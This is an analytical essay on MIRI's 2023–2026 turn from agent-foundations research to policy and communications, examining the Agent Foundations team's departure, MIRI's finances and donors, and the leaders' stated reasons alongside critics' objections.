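MIRI began shifting to policy months before it announced the change. In February 2023, Bourgon started a trial as head of the organisation and Yudkowsky gave a widely heard interview on the podcast *Bankless*. In March, Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI made Bourgon's position official in June, and MIRI (2023) announced it publicly in October, adding that technical research was no longer its top priority, "at least for the foreseeable future". Soares said the appointment mostly made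 official what was already happening, so the new chief executive does not seem to have caused the change in direction.

MIRI had also hired two managers, Lisa Thiergart for research and Gretta Duleba for communications. Thiergart's job included growing new research teams, so MIRI evidently did not plan to stop doing research. But Duleba thought MIRI was unlikely to set up a whole policy division, partly because American charities of its type are allowed to spend only a limited share of their budget on influencing legislation.

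In January 2024 MIRI set out three objectives in order:

1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better.
2. Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal.
3. Research: continue a range of projects, including technical alignment research and work that supports the other two objectives.

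MIRI said in the same update that it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team. In a footnote, Thiergart disagreed with the new order of priorities. She thought MIRI was comparatively good at research and should keep a substantial focus on it, while turning towards work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She suggested drawing on the experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this purpose.

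In April, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications staff, announced that MIRI was launching a technical governance team to research the technical means of policy. The team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI wanted it to have five to eight people by the end of the year.

MIRI closed the Visible Thoughts Project in May, having found neither the dataset nor the organiser it had hoped for. MIRI (2024) explained that a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful two or more years later. The project concerned the sort of AI that companies were already building, rather than agent foundations, so MIRI was not simply dropping abstract theory in favor of practical alignment work.

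In the spring of 2024, MIRI appears to have been replacing one kind of staff with another rather than running out of money. It went through two closures in two months, but it was hiring writers and governance researchers at the same time, and Stewart described the organisation as growing again.

### The team's departure

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was "parting ways" with the Agent Foundations team. It attributed the decision to Soares and Yudkowsky's growing pessimism, but praised the team's "stellar work" and thanked it for many years of service.

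The leaders had considered at least two alternatives, including giving the team a new focus. MIRI did not say what that focus would have been, though at least one manager, Thiergart, had suggested a concrete idea in January.

The other option was to make the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that isn't a legal entity. Restricted funding can be spent only on a stated purpose. MIRI's model for this arrangement was AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. The team would have chosen its own research, and MIRI would have handled legal and financial matters.

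If the restricted funding was to come from outside donors, sponsorship would have cost MIRI little, and a shortage of cash could hardly explain why it rejected this option. If MIRI was to provide the money itself, the option was more expensive. MIRI did not make clear which it meant, and it gave no reason for preferring a complete separation. Its leaders may have wanted fewer things to look after. When they closed the Visible Thoughts Project a month earlier, they wrote that a lack of executive capacity was holding back many of their ambitions.

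A reader commenting on MIRI's newsletter on LessWrong was surprised by the choice. They understood why agent foundations no longer fitted an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development. But a pause is useful because it gives people extra time to do something, and the reader asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems it thought somebody would eventually have to solve. Even if much smarter people end up doing the work, as Soares and Yudkowsky hope, they would presumably want as much earlier research as possible to build on. This seems a good objection to refusing sponsorship, though not to moving MIRI's own staff and attention elsewhere.

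Demski's word for the same event, "eliminated", is blunter, but the two accounts do not really conflict on the facts. MIRI wrote that "we decided" on the separation after its senior leaders had looked at the alternatives, so the researchers did not resign. "Parting ways" could suggest that they did, or that both sides wanted the separation, so "eliminated" more accurately describes what happened to the team as a part of MIRI.

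Demski's account also shows that the decision took a long time and that the team had a chance to respond. He wrote that engaging with the process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. If so, MIRI's leaders were reconsidering the team's future soon after they had told the public, in January, that their alignment research programmes would continue. When Demski wrote, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that he should carry on with roughly the same research, so at least some of his former colleagues evidently still thought it worth doing, though not at MIRI.

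### The communications and governance teams

Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's research was not a form of outreach, and that plenty of other people were already doing outreach. By 2024, MIRI was building an outreach team. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. The main audience was policymakers and their staff. MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they rely on, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. In the meantime, MIRI wanted governments and AI companies to take the smaller step of building an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decide to.

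By late 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Its largest project was their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Reviewers were sharply divided. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, and said the purpose was to raise an alarm. MIRI, which was asking for donations at the time, reported that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but conceded that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Interviews with Soares and Yudkowsky had received millions of views, though view counts don't show whether the argument persuaded people.

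The Technical Governance Team began by answering requests for comment. In spring 2024 it wrote to American agencies about AI models that anyone can download and about how the government buys AI, and to the United Nations about its plans for governing AI. It later joined working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI. In 2025 it published a research agenda, listed on EA Forum as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

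The team's best-known work is on what a halt to AI development would look like. It helped Soares and Yudkowsky write an annotated draft treaty, which they released alongside the book. In November 2025 the team followed this with a fuller draft of an international agreement prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Until then it had mostly studied broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that advanced AI requires. MIRI said it would now work on details legislators could use, such as which laws would require chips to carry tamper-proof verification mechanisms and what engineers would have to develop first. In late 2025 a Canadian parliamentary committee and a United Nations scientific advisory board heard from MIRI staff. This is a reasonable record for a team less than two years old, although no government has adopted its proposals.

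In 2026 MIRI continued in the same direction. *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* describes a research fellowship that the governance team announced for roughly 5 to 20 people. MIRI also wrote memos on current events, including one about an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry on its own. Another memo, updated in October, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that China is willing to coordinate on AI, according to *MIRI updates*. This is relevant to the common objection that China would never agree to a halt.

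The communications team had planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people use what it already had. But at the end of June it launched AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. In MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the team said it hoped these other topics would draw in readers who do not already worry about extinction. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January.

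### The alignment research that remained

At the end of 2024, half a year after the team had left, MIRI (2024) said that it still supported some alignment research. A year later it described this as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", without naming the researchers or their topics.

MIRI does not seem to have reported on this work since. Its posts from 2026 are about governance, AI news, the book and fundraising. It is also hard to tell from its budget how much technical research continues, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research. It is unclear whether the three leaders still have separate budgets for technical research, or whether anyone at MIRI now works on alignment full time.

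## How secure was MIRI's money when it decided?

When the Agent Foundations team left in June 2024, MIRI had enough money to pay all its staff, including the team, for more than two years. But most of that money came from gifts in 2020 and 2021. Donors had given little since then, and MIRI's reserves were shrinking by more than $4 million a year, so it would need new donors within a few years.

### The accounts from 2018 to 2024

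The table uses MIRI's tax returns, which American charities have to publish every year, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Amounts are in millions of dollars. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, a good approximation of its reserves. Runway is net assets divided by that year's expenses, or how many years MIRI could have kept spending at the same rate with no income.

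| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Runway (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.3 |

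On these returns, a gain or loss on an investment counts as revenue only once the charity sells it. In 2022 MIRI's expenses exceeded its revenue by $3.4 million, but its net assets fell by $5.9 million because investments it still held lost value.

MIRI began 2023, the year it made policy its priority, with 4.5 years of runway. If its reserves fell evenly through 2024, it had about $17.5 million when the team left, or 2.7 years of spending at that year's rate. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out MIRI's income. If income and spending had stayed at their 2023 and 2024 levels, the money would have lasted about four years.

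MIRI's finances were much tighter in December 2020, when it gave up on the 2017 research directions. It was spending more than in any other year in the table and had only 1.2 years of runway. A shortage of money is therefore a more plausible explanation for that decision than for the one in 2024. But MIRI was used to small reserves. MIRI (2024) described just over two years of runway as more than it had typically had when it ran fundraisers. When its reserves tripled in 2021, it did not revive the programme. It spent less that year than in 2020, and less again in 2022.

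### Where the savings came from

In early 2020 MIRI announced its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (MIRI 2020). Together with about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy gave the money as general support rather than for a particular project, and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee.

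MIRI's 2020 accounts can't include the whole grant, because contributions from all donors that year totaled slightly less than the grant. If they include half, another $3.9 million was still to come when MIRI gave up on the 2017 directions. Counting that money would raise its runway at the time from 1.2 years to about 1.7.

Two gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021 greatly changed MIRI's finances. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, published by MIRI, reports that an anonymous investor gave MIRI digital tokens, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend only $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, then made a surprise donation worth $4.4 million.

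These two donors gave more than three-quarters of MIRI's contributions in 2021, and their gifts exceeded everything MIRI had left in June 2024. Through luck or prudence, MIRI did not hold on to the cryptocurrency. Prices crashed in 2022, but by the end of that year MIRI held only about $127,000 in cryptocurrency.

### How much of the money was locked

According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025), $8.59 million of the $19.66 million MIRI had at the end of 2023 was still under the time restriction. This is about $0.5 million more than the terms of the gift suggest. MIRI probably recorded the tokens at their value on the day they arrived and then sold them for slightly less, since its 2021 tax return shows a loss of about that size on asset sales.

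A further $2.5 million became available on 1 January 2024. In June, $6.09 million was still locked and would stay so until January 2025. MIRI also held a few hundred thousand dollars that it could not use for its own work, because the money was for AI Impacts, the group it hosted under fiscal sponsorship.

That left MIRI with about $11 million it was free to spend in June 2024. It needed a little over $3 million for the rest of the year, after which the restricted money would become available. MIRI could have tripled its spending over that period without running out of unrestricted money, so the restriction was no reason to let any staff go.

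MIRI began 2024 with about $13.3 million it could spend that year, twice what it spent. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) gives a lower figure, $10.8 million, because it excludes all restricted money, including $2.5 million that MIRI could use from the start of the year.

### Savings without much income

Contributions to MIRI fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. We should expect a fall after such an exceptional year, but these later totals are also far below the $4.5 million to $5.5 million received in 2018 and 2019.

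Even these figures overstate how much donors gave to MIRI itself. Restricted money made up $921,000 of the $922,000 in grants it received in 2023 and $310,000 of the $422,000 in 2024. Apart from the large 2021 gift, the only restricted funds in MIRI's accounts for those years were for AI Impacts and a small retraining project. If the restricted grants went to those funds, MIRI received only about $280,000 for its own use in 2023 and $286,000 in 2024, around 4% of its spending in each year.

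MIRI earned more from its investments than from donors. In 2024 it made $1.4 million on them, counting gains on shares it had not sold. This income was risky, as MIRI had lost $2.1 million on its investments in 2022. If the investments had fallen by a third in the summer of 2024, MIRI would have lost about $4 million, or some seven months of spending, but it would still have had enough money for about two years.

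Donors gave so little partly because MIRI hardly asked. It spent $158,000 on fundraising in 2023 and only $22,000 in 2024, and ran no fundraiser in either year. It was still living on gifts from 2020 and 2021, and MIRI explained in December 2024 that it had also needed less money since scaling back its alignment research.

The other obvious reason is that the Open Philanthropy grant ended. In 2022 MIRI received less than half as much from all donors as Open Philanthropy alone had been giving it each year, so the foundation did not renew its support on a similar scale. It is unclear whether MIRI applied for another grant and was refused or never applied. It had little need to apply, with more than four years of runway at the end of 2021. Whether it was refused matters because MIRI's leaders would then have learned, before they changed strategy, that their largest institutional funder would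 no longer pay for the old one.

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is less likely to have hurt MIRI's finances. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major funder of AI safety work by the time the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and some groups lost grants they were counting on or had to return money. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest contributors, each of whom gave at least $500,000, and no FTX organisation is among them. FTX may have given less, but repaying even $500,000 would have taken only about 2% of MIRI's reserves at the end of 2022.

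Several of MIRI's largest donors made their money in cryptocurrency, and MIRI has found that such donors give more in boom years. The crash of 2022 probably made new gifts from such donors less likely, whether or not FTX had ever given MIRI anything.

### What the team cost

MIRI has not published the agent-foundations team's budget. In its June 2024 newsletter, *MIRI updates*, it wrote that Garrabrant "and others" were leaving, but not how many. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) allows a rough estimate. MIRI employed 28 people at some point in 2024 and spent $4.9 million on staff that year, or $175,000 per person.

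Some of the 28 worked for only part of the year, so a full-year position must have cost more than this. If MIRI had about 22 positions at any one time, each cost about $220,000. If the team had three to six members who cost about as much as other staff, it cost between $0.5 million and $1.3 million a year, excluding its share of rent and administration. That is 8% to 20% of MIRI's spending in 2024. A middle estimate is about $0.9 million, or about 14%.

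The team's size is the least certain part of this estimate, and the estimate could also be too low if the researchers were paid more than average. As a rough check, MIRI's research salaries fell by about $1 million in 2024 and by about another $1 million in 2025. The team left halfway through 2024, which would have lowered both years' totals. But other researchers also left, and MIRI was hiring for its governance team, so we can't tell from these figures how much MIRI saved when the agent-foundations team left.

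Suppose that keeping the team would have added $1 million a year to MIRI's spending. In June 2024, this would have shortened its runway from about 32 months to about 28. Losing four months of runway matters, but it would not force a charity to close a programme it believed in.

MIRI used the savings to cut its overall budget only briefly. This table shows figures in millions of dollars from the audited accounts for 2022 to 2025. The 2025 figures come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. The totals differ slightly from the tax returns because the accounting rules differ.

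| Year | Research | Outreach | Management and fundraising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.58 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 5.36 |
| 2023 | 5.10 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 7.08 |
| 2024 | 3.25 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 6.48 |
| 2025 | 1.76 | 3.80 | 2.09 | 7.66 |

Research spending rose by more than 40% in 2023, even as MIRI was making policy its priority, and then fell by almost two-thirds over the next two years. Some of the fall in 2024 is bookkeeping, because MIRI counted $220,000 of rent as a research cost in 2023 but only $38,000 in 2024. Spending on outreach quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, and by 2025 MIRI was spending more in total than before the team left.

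The 2025 accounts also list a new restricted fund of $193,000 for the "Eisenstat Research Program", apparently named after Sam Eisenstat, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI. If so, MIRI was by then managing restricted money for one researcher's work, much like the arrangement it had considered and rejected for the whole team. The sum is small, but the fund suggests that MIRI had no general objection to hosting research this way.

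### MIRI's own figures from December 2024

In December 2024 MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and end with $16 million in reserves. It later reported spending $6.5 million and having net assets of $15.2 million. The reason for the difference is unclear, but MIRI may have spent more than it thought, since the extra $0.9 million in spending is close to the $0.8 million gap between projected reserves and reported net assets.

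MIRI's projected reserves divided by its projected spending give 2.9 years of runway, while the figures in its tax return give 2.3 years. MIRI described its reserves as enough for "just over two years", because it expected to hire people and spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. It spent $7.7 million that year. At that rate, its actual reserves at the end of 2024 would have lasted almost exactly two years, the minimum it aims for.

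MIRI also said in this update that earlier in 2024 it had expected to have less than two years of reserves by December, and had planned a formal fundraiser that year. It credited lower spending than expected and a good year on the stock market for making the fundraiser unnecessary. The team's departure probably contributed to the lower spending, saving perhaps $0.5 million in the second half of the year. So MIRI's comfortable position in December isn't evidence of how things looked to its leaders in the spring, when they probably expected to finish the year slightly short of their own target.

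This is a weak reason to economise. MIRI had operated with much less than two years of reserves in 2019 and 2020, when it was expanding its research. It also expected to miss the target in 2024 partly because it had chosen to build up its communications and governance teams. It could afford the Agent Foundations team or faster growth elsewhere, but perhaps not both if it wanted to keep two years in reserve.

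### Did donors follow MIRI to its new work?

By the end of 2024, MIRI already had doubts about whether past funders would support its new work. It thought fundraising might become easier, because the danger of extinction from AI was getting more attention and the argument for the new strategy was simpler and less technical. It also thought fundraising might become harder, which would force it to scale back its plans drastically. It asked for donations partly to find out which was true.

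MIRI received about $2.3 million in contributions and grants in 2025, including part of the money from a fundraiser that December. This was much more than in 2024, but less than a third of what it spent in 2025. By the end of the year its net assets had fallen to $12.4 million, or 1.6 years of spending, its shortest runway since 2020.

MIRI (2025) set the fundraiser's target at $6 million. It expected to have $10 million in reserves at the end of the year and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it needed $6 million more to have two years of expenses in reserve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations.

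MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million. Matching money brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. More than two-thirds of the donations arrived on or after Christmas Day. MIRI called the fundraiser its most successful ever, and suggested that a weak cryptocurrency market might have held donations back.

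Returning donors gave 62% of the money, or about $1.1 million, so a fair number of MIRI's earlier supporters still supported it. But $1.1 million was only about a seventh of its planned 2026 budget. Some potential donors needed more persuading. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked why a rational funder should give to MIRI rather than to other organisations, and hoped for concrete answers.

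Two large donors then solved the problem within a few months. In January 2026 someone offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. His fortune had therefore already paid for much of MIRI's research before it helped pay for the campaign to halt AI development.

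MIRI wrote that it had roughly tripled its reserves. The fundraiser and the two later gifts took them, by its own figures, from an expected $10 million to about $26 million, more than three years of its 2026 budget. Moskovitz gave about three-fifths of the new money. MIRI's security still depended on one or two very large gifts, as it had since 2021, and its leaders could not have counted on either of these in June 2024.

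### Which kinds of funding pressure were possible?

We can rule out a shortage of money at the time as the reason the team left in 2024. The programme cost about $0.9 million a year, and MIRI already had enough money to pay the team for years. During 2024 it also signed an office lease with about $1.25 million in payments due by 2027 and spent $282,000 on improving the premises. An organisation short of cash is unlikely to take on such costs while closing a research programme.

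Pressure from a funder is unlikely but harder to exclude. MIRI was spending money that donors had already given, so no donor could threaten to cut off its current funding. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was for general support, and the only condition MIRI reported on the $15.6 million gift was about when it could spend the money. The donors also made these gifts while MIRI was mainly a research organisation, so their wishes, if they had any influence, more likely favored keeping researchers than dismissing them. Funders could still have pressed for dismissals in private conversations about future grants, which would not appear in MIRI's accounts.

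The hope of future gifts is the only financial influence that remains a serious possibility. In early 2024 MIRI was receiving very little from donors and was planning a fundraiser, so its leaders had reason to consider what donors would support. They may have expected a campaign against superintelligence to be easier to fund than mathematics that few donors could follow. But by December they said they did not know whether it would be, and MIRI had cut its fundraising spending by 86% that year, which would be odd if it were changing its work to attract donations. The $10 million from Moskovitz came about a year and a half after the team left, so it doesn't show what MIRI's leaders hoped for when they made the decision.

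## What reasons did MIRI's leaders give, and how well do they hold?

MIRI's leaders said they gave up agent-foundations research mainly because they expected very capable AI to arrive before the research could help, and because in 2023 they came to think that governments might agree to stop such AI from being built. Events have strongly supported their view of how fast AI would improve. Political interest faded after 2023 and returned much stronger in 2026, though not yet in the form MIRI wanted. Their case is weaker because AI now does some kinds of mathematics very quickly, which might speed up the research, and because a treaty would take time too.

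### The argument

Bourgon set out the reasoning in January 2024 in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI gave a shorter version that June, when it announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving. Together they amount to this:

1. AI more capable than people may be only a few years away.
2. Agent-foundations research is unlikely to yield significant results by then, and so is the rest of alignment research.
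3. In 2023 the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected.
4. So MIRI should put its effort into an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The last step is Bourgon's judgment that policy work, though very unlikely to save humanity, was more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise describes the institute as more hopeful about a halt only "relatively speaking". Arguing that governments will probably never agree to a halt therefore doesn't rebut MIRI's case. A critic has to show that research was more likely to succeed, or that MIRI could have done both.

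The first premise changed mainly because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. MIRI's staff already expected powerful AI fairly soon, but some of them found these models more impressive than they had expected. They now thought it plausible that building an AI able to destroy the world would take few or no new algorithms.

The second premise was older. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in their own 2017 research directions by the end of 2020, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". Bourgon added that most of the field was working on topics that missed the core difficulties. New evidence about AI deepened this pessimism in 2023, but MIRI had already kept the team for two years despite it.

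The third premise came from events in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI found many non-specialists' reactions quite reasonable. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon then took part in a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking those present how likely they thought doomsday was, while senators and their staff took notes.

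These were signs of attention, but nobody who signed the statement or sat in the forum had to give anything up. A halt would require companies and governments to give up a great deal. MIRI had also set its expectations low for a poor reason. In the discussion of the 2023 leadership announcement, a member of staff, apparently Duleba, explained that MIRI was used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had generalised too far from them. For a long time, many at MIRI had also thought it unwise to talk much about how powerful AI could get, in case it excited people and sped up the work. So MIRI's surprise in 2023 was good evidence that its expectations had been too low, but much weaker evidence that a treaty was achievable.

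### What a deadline does to slow research

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought human-level AI was. The median answer was 9 years, and most answered less than ten. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52.

To see how much a forecast like this matters, suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does, and an even chance of arriving within 9 years. Its chance of arriving is then about 7% a year. A research programme that needs *t* years finishes in time only if AI hasn't arrived by then. The chance of that is 2^(−*t*/9), which is a quarter for a programme that needs 18 years. The table shows the chance of finishing in time under three forecasts.

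| Years the research needs | Even chance of AI within 30 years | Within 9 years | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 68% | 18% |
| 10 | 79% | 46% | 3% |
| 20 | 63% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 46 | 35% | 3% | almost 0 |

The last row is the time between Shannon's paper on chess and Deep Blue, one of the precedents Soares used in 2015. With 30 years to go, even a programme that slow has a reasonable chance of finishing in time. On the 2023 forecast it has almost no chance, and a 20-year programme has about one chance in five.

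This is only rough, because the poll collected separate guesses rather than one shared set of probabilities, and research that arrives in time can still be useless. But it shows why the first premise was not enough to decide the question. One chance in five is low, but MIRI also expected the alternative to fail. The comparison depends on how likely the research was to work if it came in time, and on what else the same money and attention could achieve, neither of which Bourgon quantified.

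The two plans also help each other. If MIRI's campaign had a 10% chance of winning a 20-year halt, the 20-year research programme's chance of finishing in time would rise from 21% to 29%. So anyone who believes in the campaign should think somewhat better of slow research.

### More than a matter of time

When the team left, MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Yudkowsky went much further in a Twitter post, which the researcher Wei Dai copied into the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation as it stands would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, the team would have been unlikely to succeed under any of the forecasts in the table.

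Soares gave a different reason. A reply in the same discussion, apparently from a MIRI employee, quoted him as saying it was "flatly false" that he thought alignment extraordinarily hard on a technical level. He saw it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made harder because people have to master it before they have spent long working with such AI. He had lost hope because almost nobody was working on the hard parts. This is an odd reason for parting with a team that, in MIRI's words, had "made a true attempt" at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. Soares could answer that the team was trying but progressing too slowly, which is again an argument about time.

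After MIRI gave up on its 2017 research directions, an employee explained on LessWrong that it would go all-in only on an idea with a significant amount of hope, but would make sure that any unfunded idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope" got funding. No research met the higher standard, but several projects met the lower one, and the employee thought MIRI was as good a place as any to host them. By June 2024, either MIRI no longer saw even a scrap of hope in agent foundations or it had stopped applying the lower standard. MIRI's warm farewell to the team makes the second explanation more likely. If so, the decision reflected a change in what MIRI wanted to be as well as a lower opinion of the research.

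Both leaders thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Wei Dai had argued for something similar in 2011. Dai recalled that MIRI disagreed at the time because it was too confident that it could solve alignment quickly. Dai now thought MIRI was probably too confident again, in the opposite direction.

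Enhancement would also be slow. One reader estimated that breeding or selecting for intelligence would take decades or generations. Another answered that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is true, a person whose embryo was edited in 2024 would not be doing research until the 2040s. Enhancement therefore depends on a halt and cannot replace one. When readers asked why MIRI did not fund work on enhancement, someone, again apparently from MIRI's staff, replied that the institute would more likely encourage others to do so.

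Vanessa Kosoy, the co-inventor of infra-Bayesianism, asked Yudkowsky how he expected the enhanced people to solve the problem. He replied that they could do it however they liked, and that any group still needing his hints should enhance itself further. Another reader compared this to OpenAI's plan to leave much of alignment research to future AIs. The reader preferred OpenAI's plan, because people can control an AI in ways nobody would accept for a human being. The comparison overlooks that enhanced people would at least start with human values, while the AIs' values are in doubt. But both plans depend on creating a smarter successor, and people can make mistakes in creating either kind.

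### Objections from inside and outside

In her published dissent from the new priorities, Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, expected more over the next one to three years from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from regulation. She also thought government science advisers were short of technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, rather than philosophical ones written for the public. MIRI's communications staff pointed out that reporters mostly ask questions like why nobody can just unplug a dangerous AI, which you don't need to be a researcher to answer. This is a good reply about reporters, but Thiergart was thinking of people who ask harder questions.

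Her forecast has been fairly accurate. Nearly three years later, no major government has ordered a halt. *MIRI updates* records that heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees have called for a potential slowdown in the industry. However, she wanted research that regulators could use, so she was not defending the Agent Foundations team's work as it stood.

A reader also worried that MIRI would lose its skills. If somebody one day has the crucial insight, people will have to turn it quickly into mathematics, then a design, then code, so the reader thought MIRI should keep doing some technical research to stay in practice. MIRI staff replied at the time that its agent-foundations research had never stopped, which was no longer true after June 2024.

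Kosoy, whose research MIRI had funded for years, went further in criticising it. Kosoy had avoided doing so while on MIRI's payroll, though MIRI never asked for this. Kosoy thought that any serious approach to alignment needs what agent foundations was meant to provide, and that MIRI had made important progress but could have done much more. Kosoy also thought MIRI had been something of an echo chamber, had given too little attention to earlier research, and was badly organised, and called its extreme pessimism "unwarranted overconfidence". Kosoy argued that poor understanding of AI and agency is a reason to expect trouble, but also to be less sure about everything, including when AI will arrive.

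Kosoy has a research programme in the same area and so an interest in its reputation, but was also in a position to know how MIRI worked. If Kosoy is right about the organisation, the disappointing results reflect less on agent foundations and more on MIRI. This would make the separation itself easier to defend, because researchers may be better off outside a badly run organisation, provided somebody else pays them.

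Kosoy also thought MIRI had done harm beyond its own staff, because when the pioneer of a field more or less declares defeat, many people conclude that anything similar is doomed. Another LessWrong commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the work MIRI had funded but was optimistic about other theoretical programmes, such as natural abstractions (the study of whether different minds learn the same basic concepts) and singular learning theory (which applies geometry to how neural networks learn). As far as the commenter knew, the two leaders had not considered most of these programmes, so their verdict on MIRI's research could not apply to them.

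A reader of Bourgon's update thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, or at least become much less confused about it. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. Physicists in the late 1800s, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. That example is chosen with hindsight, and there are many confusions that no genius has cleared up. Still, the failure of 20 like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. But this argument favours bringing in people with different ideas, and MIRI's existing team had the ideas closest to its founders'.

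Some critics doubted the judgment behind the decision. One reader replying to Duleba complained that MIRI rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and had dismissed neural networks. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, Sabien replied that such guesses had never been central, and argued that you can be confident that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat you even though you cannot predict its moves.

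That is a fair defence of a forecast about the final outcome. It does not help much with agent foundations, because whether a theory will be useful in ten years depends on what happens along the way. Soares and Yudkowsky had a mixed record on that kind of question, since they had also picked the 2017 directions. But most ambitious research programmes fail, so it is much easier to predict correctly that one will fail than to pick one that will succeed.

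### Low morale

Soares admitted in the October 2023 announcement that morale at MIRI had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Bourgon said in the discussion that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had been most optimistic about, and had found no new ones that gave them much hope. They were open about their despair, and Bourgon thought it had been rough on the organisation to hear so much of it from both its chief executive and its founder. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky publicly announced on 1 April 2022, supposedly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

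Despair can be a reasonable response to bad evidence, and MIRI's staff would say theirs was, but it can also affect how people read later evidence. After several years of disappointment in one line of work, almost any new one looks attractive, and MIRI had not yet had a failure in policy. Soares himself linked the improvement in morale to the new political possibilities. Some other MIRI researchers were more optimistic about the technical work throughout, so the leaders' low spirits probably made the research look somewhat worse than it was, though it is unclear by how much.

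### The deadline since 2023

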